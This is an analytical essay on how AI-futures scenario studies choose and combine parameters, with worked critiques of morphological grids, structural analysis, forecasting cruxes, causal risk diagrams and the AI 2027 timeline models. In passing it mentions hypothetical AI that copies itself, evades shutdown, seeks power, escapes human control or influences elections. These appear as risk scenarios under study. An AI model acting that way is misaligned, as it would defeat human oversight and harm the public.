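The main problem is that averaging two ratings doesn't test whether the values are compatible. The study's "low" capability, in which AI hardly improves, contradicts its "fast" takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days. A morphological check would reject this pair, removing 944,784 configurations, or one in 16. Averaging instead gives the pair an impact of 64.5 and a likelihood of 36. High-level AI that arrives in under 20 years and is developed by a lone individual is at least possible, but it gets almost the same scores, 67 and 36.5. An algorithm given only these numbers would probably put both pairs in the same group.

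The average is also a poor guide to how likely a combination is, because a combination can't be more likely than its least likely part. Yet human-level AI with a competitive takeoff scores 53 for likelihood, higher than the 51 for human-level AI.

Clustering by score groups values that respondents considered similarly harmful or likely, whether or not they fit together in one scenario. The four highest-impact values in the table above, from fast takeoff to a timeline under 20 years, all ended up in Emergence. That combination is plausible, and many researchers would have chosen it without a survey, but the procedure would have favoured it even if it were implausible.

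The region where AI is developed is a more worrying case. Respondents rated the impact of development in the US or EU at 20 and in the Asia-Pacific region at 66. These ratings are the most likely reason that AI comes from the West in the three milder scenarios and from elsewhere in the most harmful one. Nobody had judged whether a fast takeoff was more compatible with an Asian project than with an American one, but a reader could easily take the most harmful scenario as evidence that it is.

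The number of scenarios was also a choice, because *K*-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests, whether or not the data fall into groups. Kilian and colleagues say the number is up to the user and suggest a few large groups for detailed stories or up to ten for finer distinctions. When they analysed the ratings as a network, looking for values whose ratings rose and fell together, they found two communities, one leaning towards slow takeoff and widely distributed AI and the other towards fast takeoff and centralised AI.

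Some of the values overlap, as the authors concede, and this bothered some respondents. For example, the appendix describes the timeline value "less than 20 years" as before 2040 and "20 to 40 years" as between 2035 and 2070, so 2037 fits both. A consistency check might also have caught a contradiction in Shadow Intelligent Networks. The manuscript calls it a low-capability scenario, but defines its central value, an "AI ecology", as systems that reach human and superhuman ability in many fields.

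The manuscript's numbers are also inconsistent. The text gives 47 values, but there are 46 in the results table, in the appendix's definitions of the 14 parameters, and in the multiplication that produces 15,116,544. By the formula for *P*, 46 values distributed this way make 981 pairs of values from different parameters, but the manuscript reports 1,120 pairs after inconsistent ones were removed. Even 47 values could form only 1,081 different pairs, including pairs within the same parameter.

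The appendix offers a possible explanation. After the 14 parameters, it defines three "superintelligence scenarios", such as the internet becoming intelligent as a whole, and values with similar names appear in the network analysis. Counting these scenarios as a fifteenth parameter gives 49 values and 1,119 pairs, one short of the reported number. If so, the consistency step removed almost no pairs of values from different parameters. This would fit the manuscript's only example of an inconsistent pair, a value paired with itself.

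The discrepancy matters less than the fact that the authors clustered about a thousand pairs without ever checking which of the 15 million configurations were possible. They had originally planned to rank the consistency of each pair and perhaps interview experts afterwards, according to *AI Alternative Futures*, the call for survey participants. In the comments, its author calls the survey "rather ambiguous" and says that six months was a short time for such a project.

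The study is still useful as a broad list of parameters and a record of what respondents feared and expected in 2022. Its scenarios also give some attention to risks from many interacting systems, which a study focused on a single powerful AI would miss. A team could build on it by judging whether each of the 981 pairs is compatible, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes per pair. It could then group the remaining configurations by the values they share, or by which policy works best in them.

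### Do millions of combinations make scenario planning impossible?

In IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023), the management professor Stefan Michel argues that AI involves too many interacting factors for scenarios to be useful. He lists 24 technologies that interact with AI, such as quantum computing, robotics and blockchain, and reports ChatGPT's calculation that they have 16,777,239 combinations. He argues that a company would need to follow all of them, which is impossible, so he recommends that companies concentrate on learning and experimenting with AI instead.

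The calculation is slightly wrong, since 2²⁴ is 16,777,216. More importantly, 2²⁴ counts every possible selection from the list, including those with only one technology or none. There are only 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. If each technology either advances quickly or doesn't, a morphological check would require 276 × 4 = 1,104 judgements, slightly more than for the grid of Kilian and colleagues. Some entries also overlap, such as "advanced machine learning algorithms" and "deep learning and neural networks", so a team that merged them would have fewer judgements to make.

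Michel could object that a pairwise check can't find an effect that appears only when five technologies are combined, and he expects many technologies to interact in ways that nobody can foresee. This limitation is a good reason to experiment and to revise scenarios often, but it applies to any plan that depends on how technology develops, including a plan for what to learn. A company still has to decide which systems to buy and whom to train before it knows how the technologies will interact.

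A company may also need far fewer scenarios than there are configurations. If it has three options, it can sort all 16.8 million configurations into three groups by which option is best, with ties going to either. It doesn't need to distinguish between configurations in the same group. If progress in blockchain would never change its choice, it can drop blockchain and halve the number of configurations. If only six of the 24 technologies could change its choice, 64 configurations remain, few enough to go through by hand.

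## How can a long list of candidates be cut to a short one?

A team that asks what could shape the future of AI will soon have dozens of candidate parameters, far more than it can use. It can shorten the list in at least four ways: look at where each candidate sits in a chain of causes, work out how strongly each one influences the rest, ask which of the user's assumptions each would challenge, or estimate how much knowing the candidate's value would change a forecast. These methods can produce very different short lists.

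### Nine parameters out of 25

*Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, a 2025 set of scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, began with 25 parameters, though its published tables contain only 22. The team judged each parameter decision-relevant, meaning that a change in it could redirect billions in AI investment, reshape international agreements or change the priorities of safety research. Decision-relevance is a better test than the size of a parameter's effect on the world. But the team applied it by discussion and published no scores, so outsiders can't tell which parameters only just qualified.

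The team then cut the list to nine by a criterion it calls causal independence. A core parameter should be neither too far upstream, among the remote causes of what the study is about, nor too far downstream, among the consequences. It should also depend as little as possible on the other core parameters. The nine are all yes-or-no questions:

| Parameter | The answer is yes if… |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably plan and carry out well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paying jobs, and roughly match people on tests of such abilities |
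| Automated AI R&D | AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools can prevent misuse that would kill over a million people, cause over 100 billion in damage or shift an election by over 3% |
| Scalable alignment | Somebody knows a method that robustly gives AI its developer's goals, even when AI is too capable for people to judge its work accurately |
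| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model that took more than 10²⁷ calculations to train |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects, such as investments of over $10 billion, to beat the other to a decisive advantage |
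| Multilateral AI safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the development of AI above some threshold |

These parameters are not strictly independent. The Centre says that misuse can affect the chance of an arms race or a treaty, and that open-weight models limit how far one developer can pull ahead. Causal independence is a matter of degree, so the team had to judge how much dependence to accept.

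### What is lost by dropping causes and consequences

The case for dropping an upstream factor is that the core parameters already carry its effects. Suppose a factor *F* influences an outcome *Y* only through a core parameter *M*. Then, once a scenario states the value of *M*, knowing *F* as well makes no difference to the probability of *Y*:

*P*(*Y* | *M*, *F*) = *P*(*Y* | *M*)

Public backlash roughly fits this description. The Centre defines it as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. A backlash on this scale would make a treaty more likely and might stop companies from training ever larger models. The scenarios already contain these main effects, because the treaty is a core parameter and progress shows up in whether AI research is automated. The Centre similarly set aside a global recession and a chip shortage because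 both act mainly by slowing progress.

Discontinuous takeoff fits less well. The Centre defines it as a leading developer going from 50% automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, and calls it upstream because it "mostly leads to a higher chance of misalignment". But a sudden takeoff would also leave governments no time to react and could turn a lead of a few weeks into a decisive one, whether or not anyone knows how to align AI. If the study's user is deciding how fast its institutions need to act, takeoff speed belongs in the set.

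Dropping an upstream factor can also hide something the user controls. The Centre lists information security at AI companies as upstream, since poor security matters mostly because it lets models leak and helps China catch up. A government that could require strict security should still include it among its options, even if it is not a parameter.

Upstream factors cut from the list can still appear as events in the stories. The Centre dropped a disruption of Taiwan's chip industry from the core set, but an invasion of Taiwan slows AI development in one of its published endings. A failure to overcome the shortage of training data, another rejected candidate, helps to explain why progress stalls in the Plateau scenario. This is a sensible use for them, because a story has to include causes that the grid can leave out.

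The argument for dropping downstream factors is that they add little once the core parameters are fixed. The Centre put three factors in this group: a billion weekly AI users, AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence, and job loss, meaning that AI raises US unemployment by at least 5 percentage points. It reasons that job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are, which the parameter for automated research partly captures.

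The word "partly" matters a great deal in a study of labour policy. Suppose an employment ministry must choose between spending on retraining and spending on income support. It considers two futures in which AI agents are equally capable and the Centre's nine core parameters all have the same values. In one, companies use the agents to expand and need workers with new skills, while in the other they use the agents to replace staff and there are few jobs to retrain for. The ministry should choose differently in the two futures, so it should make job loss a core parameter. It should treat automated AI research as the upstream factor, since research matters to this decision mainly through its effect on jobs. The UK government moved in this direction in the 2026 edition of its scenarios, which separated job displacement from adoption.

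### From 512 configurations to 210

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 configurations. The Centre shortened this list by looking at pairs and triplets of values, much as in a consistency check, and published four rules for what to exclude:

- Unsolved alignment without automated AI research, because AI would then be less likely to become capable enough for misalignment to be a critical concern.
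- Escalating rivalry without automated AI research, because governments would have too little reason to race.
- A clear front-runner together with a narrow US lead, unless there is a multilateral agreement.
- Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.

The rules link the parameters in three separate groups, so the number of remaining configurations is easy to calculate:

| Parameters | Combinations | Excluded | Left |
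|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, alignment, rivalry | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Open-weight models, guardrails | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Front-runner, narrow US lead, agreement | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Useful agents | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the top row, all four combinations with automated research remain. Of the four without it, only the one with solved alignment and no escalating rivalry remains. The total is 5 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 210 combinations, or 41% of the original 512.

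The rules change the mix of configurations as well as their number. Half of the original configurations have automated AI research, compared with 80% of those that remain (168 of 210). Applied literally, the rules also imply that somebody has solved alignment in every world where progress is slow. The Centre argues that alignment matters less in those worlds, which would justify merging the "solved" and "unsolved" versions but not deleting the unsolved ones.

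The rule about rivalry is debatable too. Governments can race for a technology because they expect it to work, and the years before AI research is automated may be the best time to negotiate an end to the race. A study without scenarios with such early races can't show whether early diplomacy would help.

The open-weight rule excludes the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. The Centre says it left this out "not because it is unlikely", but because futures with misuse are more relevant to policy and it wanted fewer scenarios. The same rule would be a mistake in a study of whether to restrict open models, because a ban will look better than it should if misuse follows in every future with open models. A Bright Winter, one of the published endings, partly offsets this, since open-source AI spreads widely in it without a catastrophe.

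The Centre also appears to have made a mistake in coding this rule. The written rule excludes open models that nobody misuses on a large scale, while the code excludes open models combined with inadequate guardrails, which is closer to the opposite. Either version removes one of four combinations, so the total is still 210.

The inconsistent definition of a narrow US lead is more serious. The table of parameters defines it as less than one year, but the explanation of the third rule describes the US as at least one year ahead. Under the table's definition, the rule makes sense for American front-runners, because a company that is a year ahead of everyone is a year ahead of China, so the US lead isn't narrow. Under the other definition, the two values are compatible, and the rule would remove the world in which a single American company is far ahead.

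Even the table's definition handles a Chinese lead badly. The parameter has only two values, so a world in which China leads has to count as one where the US is less than a year ahead. The rule then removes every world with a clear Chinese lead and no agreement, though policymakers would surely want to consider those worlds. A third value, "China ahead", would solve the problem.

The rules also keep some doubtful combinations. In 84 of the 210 configurations, AI agents can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do five-step tasks from ordinary jobs. This might happen if the agents were very specialised, but it is at least as doubtful as a race without automated research. Excluding these 84 would leave 126 configurations.

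### From 210 configurations to ten endings

The team then grouped the remaining configurations into about ten narratives, which it thought was as many as readers could take in. It started from important states of the world, such as an escalating contest between the US and China. A typical version of that contest has automated AI research, a narrow American lead and no treaty. The third rule then excludes a clear front-runner. This leaves two possibilities for agents, two for alignment and three for open models and guardrails combined, so the narrative covers 12 configurations.

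The team asked whether differences within such a group would change the scenario's implications, and didn't write separate stories if they wouldn't. The principle is reasonable, but it depends on what the team counts as a difference. Solving alignment might hardly change the plot of an arms race, yet it could change the best policy from stopping the race to trying to win it.

Twenty outside experts, most of them from research groups and think tanks, then commented on drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Some experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so the team wrote an ending for each outcome. After Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released competitive open models, the team also added an ending in which AI development is more widely distributed.

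The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* ended up with five main scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. It presents them on only two axes, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. The other parameters remain in the stories. Two axes are easier to remember than a nine-part code, but a reader who looks only at them will not see that alignment or a treaty could matter just as much.

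### Counting indirect influences

The Centre's team decided by discussion what was upstream and what was downstream. Structural analysis, an approach that took off in the late 1960s, does this with a matrix. In 1974, during a study of nuclear energy in France, Michel Godet and a colleague proposed a way of ranking the variables that became a standard in the field. Arcade, Godet and colleagues, in *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, describe the steps:

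1. Define the scope of the study, list up to about 80 variables that might matter, and agree on what each one means.
2. Take every variable in turn and ask whether it directly influences each of the others. Grade the influence from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong), or leave the cell empty. Seventy variables require 70 × 69 = 4,830 such questions.
3. Add up each row to get a variable's influence, and each column to get its dependence.
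4. Multiply the matrix by itself several times to count the indirect influences, and rank the variables again.

Three variables from the Centre's study are enough to show what the multiplication adds. Poor information security at AI companies can lead to powerful open-weight models, because thieves may publish what they steal. Open-weight models can lead to large-scale misuse. To keep the example simple, suppose there are no other direct influences and ignore their strength:

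| Influence of… | on security | on open-weight models | on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Open-weight models | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Misuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Security and open-weight models tie, with one direct influence each. Now call this matrix *A* and multiply it by itself. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of *A*² is

(*A*²)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *a*ᵢₖ*a*ₖⱼ

which is the number of two-step paths from variable *i* to variable *j*. The only such path here runs from security through open-weight models to misuse. Counting both direct and indirect influences gives:

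| | Influence | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 2 | 0 |
| Open-weight models | 1 | 1 |
| Misuse | 0 | 2 |

Security is now the most influential variable. Real matrices contain thousands or even millions of paths, too many to trace by hand, so software counts them. The ranking usually stabilizes once the software has counted paths of four or five steps. In a study of an African country that Arcade and colleagues reproduce, including indirect influences raised the quality of state intervention from eighth to second and lowered the productivity of investment from third to tenth.

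Analysts then plot influence against dependence and sort the variables into four main types:

- Determinant variables have a lot of influence and little dependence. Security is one in the example.
- Relay variables have a lot of both, so an action on them can rebound in unpredictable ways.
- Result variables have little influence and a lot of dependence, like misuse.
- Excluded variables have little of either, and the team can usually drop them.

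Arcade and colleagues recommend building scenarios around variables that are causes rather than consequences. This agrees with how the Centre treated job loss but not with how it treated security, which the Centre dropped because security was a cause of other parameters. Causes are good places to intervene or to watch for early signs of change, while the parameters they affect are better for describing the situation that a policy will have to cope with.

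One extra link can change the ranking, at least when there are few variables. Suppose that large-scale misuse also leads companies to improve their security. This adds a 1 to the matrix and turns the chain into a loop. All three variables then have equal influence and equal dependence, however many steps the software counts, so none of them is upstream. Arcade and colleagues suggest merging the variables in a loop into one larger variable. The Centre's lists may contain a similar loop, since job loss, which it calls downstream, could cause a public backlash, which it calls upstream.

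Structural analysis is also slow. A full exercise takes three to six months, including a two- to three-day seminar to fill in a large matrix, and works best with no more than 12 people. According to Arcade and colleagues, about 80% of the results confirm what the group already thought. They consider this a partial validation of the method, but it is weak evidence because the same people filled in the matrix. The surprising 20% are more valuable if the group can trace the paths behind them and still finds those paths convincing.

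The main drawback of choosing parameters by their influence is that influence doesn't measure uncertainty or relevance to a decision. A variable can rank first even if everyone knows what value it will have, or if it affects all of the user's options equally.

### Starting from what the user already assumes

A quicker approach starts with the user's own picture of the future. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues call this picture the "ghost scenario". It consists of the assumptions, often unstated, on which an organisation's present strategy depends. The planner identifies these assumptions, chooses a few to challenge, and writes scenarios in which they prove false.

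The Finnish food company Fazer interviewed senior managers and found 15 assumptions, many of them about supplies of raw materials. The planners and the management team then narrowed the list to three or four. Fazer had thought of climate change mainly as a reason to cut its emissions, but one of the new scenarios described failing harvests of the crops its products depend on. The company had about half a dozen draft scenarios within two months.

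Unum Limited, a British insurer that covers employees against illness and loss of income, did the same for its 2030 strategy. Its executives had mostly extrapolated current trends and expected AI to disrupt employment only moderately. The strategy team grouped their assumptions into 15 topics and eventually chose two parameters: whether AI would mainly displace jobs or create skilled new ones, and how far the government would intervene, especially in the labour market. The company compared the ghost scenario with three alternatives set in 2040.

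Unum makes the opposite choice from the Centre. It sells benefits through employers, so it can lose its customers if jobs disappear, no matter who wins the race to build advanced AI. It has little use for a parameter such as scalable alignment, unless it would need a different insurance strategy if AI escaped human control.

This method makes it easy to explain why each parameter is in the set, because the user may have to change an existing plan if an assumption is false. It also treats a team's confidence in an assumption as a reason to list it. This avoids a weakness of ranking by impact and uncertainty, where the team leaves out whatever it is sure of.

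But the same managers still choose which assumptions to challenge, and they may avoid the ones their careers depend on. They also can't list assumptions they don't notice. An outsider can help by asking what would have to be true for each major investment to pay off.

The evidence for the method is two success stories, each from a company where one author works. Ramirez and colleagues report that managers found the scenarios useful, but they don't compare them with scenarios built another way. It is also too early to tell whether the companies made better decisions.

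### Questions that would change a forecast

Forecasters have instead looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change what somebody believes about a larger question. In the Forecasting Research Institute project described earlier, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks looking for events by 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100.

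*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes cutting a list in stages. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into 33 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each question. The researchers then reworked a few of the best into more precise questions, and participants spent about an hour on each of those.

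The score for a question depends on how likely each answer is and how much it would change the person's forecast. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *c* the answer to the question, yes or no. The value of information is

*V* = Σ *P*(*c*) · [*P*(*U*|*c*) log (*P*(*U*|*c*) / *P*(*U*)) + *P*(not *U*|*c*) log (*P*(not *U*|*c*) / *P*(not *U*))], summed over both answers

A question's score is its *V* as a percentage of the maximum, which is the *V* of a question that would settle the matter completely. In one of the study's examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If this happens, her estimate will rise to 28%; otherwise, it will fall to 15.7%. This question scores about 2%, similar to several of the best questions for the worried group.

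This measure counts changes in belief whether or not they would change what anyone does, so it differs from the value of perfect information to a decision-maker. For example, Alice might support the same policies at 15.7% as at 28%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much the answer to each question would reduce the disagreement between a worried participant and a skeptic. One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. For the median pair, the answer was expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

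This is so little partly because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later. If a skeptic now puts the risk at 0.1%, the chance that they will later put it at 1% or more is at most 0.1/1, or 10%. A very confident person therefore can't consistently expect any single question to change their mind much.

The two groups also needed different information. The best questions for the worried group were about alignment, dangerous abilities and war between major powers. For skeptics, they included whether a technology that could kill everyone was on the way and whether an AI would deliberately influence an election. Questions about faster American economic growth and compulsory testing of AI models had no value for the median person in either group. A list of parameters chosen by one group could therefore leave out what the other considers most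 important, even if both care about the same outcome.

In *Conditional Trees*, a related project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked people to arrange such events in order. In interviews of about an hour, 21 experts and three superforecasters each estimated the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would noticeably change this estimate. Assuming that event had happened, they named another that could happen by a later date, and so on. The resulting tree shows how the estimated risk changes along each branch.

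The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these quick judgements and a separate ranking on behalf of experts to choose 13 questions for closer study, which they compared with popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One of the best questions was whether AI systems would, for example, prevent at least 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election.

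These results come from very few people, and all eight superforecasters had already taken part in the institute's earlier project. The popular questions were also easy to beat, since nobody had written them to be informative about extinction. The most useful finding for choosing parameters may be that the quick filter can reject good questions. As a check, McCaslin and colleagues randomly chose two questions that had done badly in the filter and included them in the longer survey, where experts gave one of them the second-highest score. Any team that rejects most of its candidates after a minute's thought could run the same check, and should expect to find that it has rejected a good one.

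A good crux can still be a bad parameter. The most informative question for each group was whether people they trusted would change their minds about the risk. Such a change would be strong evidence that something had happened, but a government can't plan for respected researchers becoming less worried without knowing why they would. McCaslin and colleagues also didn't require the links in their trees to be causal, so an event may raise the forecast only because it tends to occur in dangerous worlds. Regulation, for example, could make AI safer but also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to regulate.

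Several good cruxes may also contain much the same information. The Forecasting Research Institute says that the 22 participants didn't estimate how the answers to their questions were correlated. A team that wants five parameters should choose the best question, rescore the others as if it already knew the answer to that one, and repeat until it has five, rather than take the five highest initial scores.

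### Where the four ways disagree

Applied to some of the candidates above, the four ways would probably give these verdicts:

| Candidate | Position in the causal chain | Structural analysis | User's assumptions | Change in a forecast of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security at AI companies | Drop, as upstream | Keep, as determinant | Keep if the user's plans rely on secrets staying secret | Keep if a major theft would change the forecast |
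| Scalable alignment | Keep | Keep if it influences many other variables | Keep if the user's plans assume that AI stays under control | Keep for worried experts, drop for skeptics |
| Job loss | Drop, as downstream | Drop, unless it feeds back through public opinion | Keep for an insurer like Unum | Probably drop |
| Trusted researchers become less worried | Drop, as downstream | Drop, as a result | Usually drop | Keep |

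The methods' results differ most for candidates near the ends of a causal chain. A government comparing policies has good reason to follow the Centre and describe the middle of the chain, where it can most easily see the conditions a policy must cope with. If it wants to know where a small change would have the largest effect, it should look earlier in the chain, which structural analysis is designed to do. An agency deciding what to monitor would naturally choose cruxes, because a warning sign is useful even if it causes nothing.

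Unlike the others, the ghost scenario needs a user with an existing strategy. A new regulator may not have one yet, and a report for the general public has too many users with different assumptions. An organisation that does have a strategy can start with the assumptions behind it. The planners can list these in a few weeks and then use a causal diagram to remove duplicates, such as "customers will keep hiring" and "unemployment will stay low".

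## What do causal and simulation models require of their parameters?

A planner who lists configurations can leave the links between parameters vague, as long as the values don't contradict each other. But a causal diagram has to show which parameters influence which others, and a numerical model also needs a formula for each link and a number for each parameter. This added detail lets a researcher use either kind of model to estimate how much a policy would change the outcome.

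### Why a diagram keeps the intermediate causes

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke et al., 2022) presents such a diagram of the debates about catastrophic risks from AI. It extends Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier map of the main disagreements, using the literature and conversations with experts. Convergence Analysis counts 26 main parameters in it, each with sub-parameters. The main parameters include possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, the speed of takeoff, the effects of safety research and the ways people could lose control.

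One chain in the diagram begins with whether advanced AI is a goal-directed agent, which affects whether it will try to modify itself or design successors. If it tries and succeeds, takeoff could be very fast, which changes the chance of a catastrophe. A team that filtered its parameters for causal independence before a morphological analysis would drop most of these steps, because each one depends heavily on the step before.

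An invented example shows why a causal model needs them. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be an agent or not. An agent has an 80% chance of designing successors, and any other system has a 10% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 30% if AI designs successors and 5% if it doesn't. Then:

*P*(successors) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

*P*(catastrophe) = 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.1625

A researcher could leave out the middle step and write that the risk is 25% with an agent and 7.5% without one. The average risk is still 16.25%. Suppose a government is considering a monitoring scheme that would halve an agent's chance of designing successors. In the full version, the researcher changes 0.8 to 0.4 and the average risk falls to 11.25%. The short version contains no number that the scheme would change directly, so the researcher would have to guess its effect on the final risk.

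Convergence Analysis considers this the main advantage of the approach. A strategy is a change to one parameter, and because the diagram ends in catastrophes, nobody has to judge separately how each scenario turns out. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), an earlier model, had the same purpose. It used a fault tree, which works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could produce it. It also marked where an intervention could interrupt those events.

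### When the diagram is wrong

A causal model's results are only as good as the causal links it assumes. Convergence Analysis calls the method fragile because it takes a lot of work to set up and a simple diagram is unlikely to capture something as complex and unprecedented as AI. It adds that safety engineers have moved away from simple chains of cause and effect for similar reasons.

In Clarke and colleagues' diagram, an arrow means that information about one parameter changes the estimate of another, whether or not the first causes the second. Such arrows are enough for estimating a risk, but not always for testing a strategy. A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but holding the needle up won't prevent the storm. Before treating a strategy as a change to a parameter, the user has to check that the arrows leading out of that parameter are causal.

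The diagram also can't contain loops. If rivalry between countries speeds up AI progress and progress increases rivalry, the researcher must either leave out one arrow or create separate parameters for rivalry this year, progress next year, and so on.

Some members of the project later quantified a much smaller model. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses an argument by Joe Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires six things to happen, such as people building AI systems that seek power and then failing to stop them. Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates for the six steps gives a risk of about 5%. When the modellers replaced each estimate with a wide range of estimates, the median risk fell to about 0.75%. If they had assumed that catastrophe happens unless six problems are all solved, the same change would have raised the median.

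When a model multiplies uncertain probabilities, a researcher who reports only the median can make the risk look lower or higher by choosing whether to model the steps needed for catastrophe or those needed for survival. Suppose two steps each have a probability of 0.5, so the chance that both happen is 0.25. Now suppose the researcher thinks each probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the other. The product could be 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.81, so its median is 0.09 but its mean is still 0.25. If catastrophe requires both steps, the median risk falls from 25% to 9%. If survival requires both, the median risk rises from 75% to 91%. The mean risk doesn't change in either case, and the mean is what matters for a decision based on expected value.

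Other structural choices also change the mean. Another modeller reworked Carlsmith's argument so that events such as a solution to alignment could prevent the catastrophe by happening first. The estimated risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

### Units and ranges

Each parameter in a numerical model needs a value with a unit, rather than a label like "fast" or "hard", and a range if the value is uncertain. The type of model determines which units make sense. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* that a model of individuals needs their attributes and interactions, while a model of totals needs the relations between factors. For instance, the intensity of the race could result from how each company behaves in a simulation of individual AI companies, whereas a model of the whole industry might need it as an input.

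The best-known numerical models of this kind accompany *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". They define this as AI that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and efficiently enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

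Their simpler model extends a trend measured by METR in the "time horizon" of AI systems. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that a system succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person one hour. These are Lifland's original parameters:

| Parameter | Central estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | None |
| Time horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 10 years of work | 1 month to 1,200 years |
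| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Shape of the trend | 45% steady doubling, 45% accelerating, 10% slowing | – |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

A computer draws a value for each parameter from its range, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. In the simulation, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

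The shape of the trend matters a great deal. Going from 15 minutes to 10 years of work (20,000 hours) takes about 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, that is 73 months. In the accelerating version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes *d* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *a*, then *n* doublings take

*t* = *d* (1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ) / *a*

With *d* = 4.5 and *a* = 0.1, this comes to only 37 months, even before AI speeds up the research.

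Lifland and Jurkovic's second model starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between those tasks and real work. Lifland expected the ability to do long tasks to take longest, with a median of 18 months at the 2024 pace of progress and a range of 2 to 144 months. Professional forecasters who estimated the same gaps expected working without outside feedback to take longest, at 18.3 months. The parameter that adds the most time can therefore depend on whose estimates the model uses.

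### What critics said about the AI 2027 models

A computational physicist who reviewed the code in 2025 objected most strongly to the 10% figure, which had no range and little evidence behind it. As *n* grows, the formula above approaches *d*/*a*, or 45 months. The accelerating trend therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, regardless of the starting point or target. When somebody changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median arrival date of 2035.

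The critic also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a time horizon of only a few months. The critic argued that a model with this many parameters can't be trusted with so little data.

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes and paid the critic $500. They defended the main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and said it was better to estimate an important factor by judgement than to leave it out. They are right on the last point, because leaving out acceleration is itself an assumption, the same as setting *a* to zero. But the critic is right that the result then depends largely on judgement, and a reader who sees thousands of simulations could easily miss this.

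A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* also challenged the list of gaps, arguing that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from real work, though the risk was worth remembering. Lifland's list does include an allowance for unknown gaps, with a median of 5.5 months, while the professional forecasters allowed 14.7 months.

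Lifland revised both models in May 2025. The median date moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research made the largest difference, adding 13 months in the first model and eight in the second. Replacing the 10% figure with a range added only one month in each, presumably because the higher and lower values mostly cancelled out in the median, although they widen the spread of dates. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported a coding error, which no change to the list of parameters would have fixed. It had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way and shifted the median by about nine months.

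### From coding to superintelligence

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* covers what happens after the superhuman coder arrives. For each step to a more capable type of AI, it needs two parameters: how long people would take without AI's help, and how many times faster AI makes the work. The first step, to an AI that matches the best human researcher, has a 15% chance of taking no time. Otherwise, people alone would need about four years (80% range: 1.5 to 10). A superhuman coder makes progress five times as fast, which reduces four years to less than ten months, and that speedup grows along the way.

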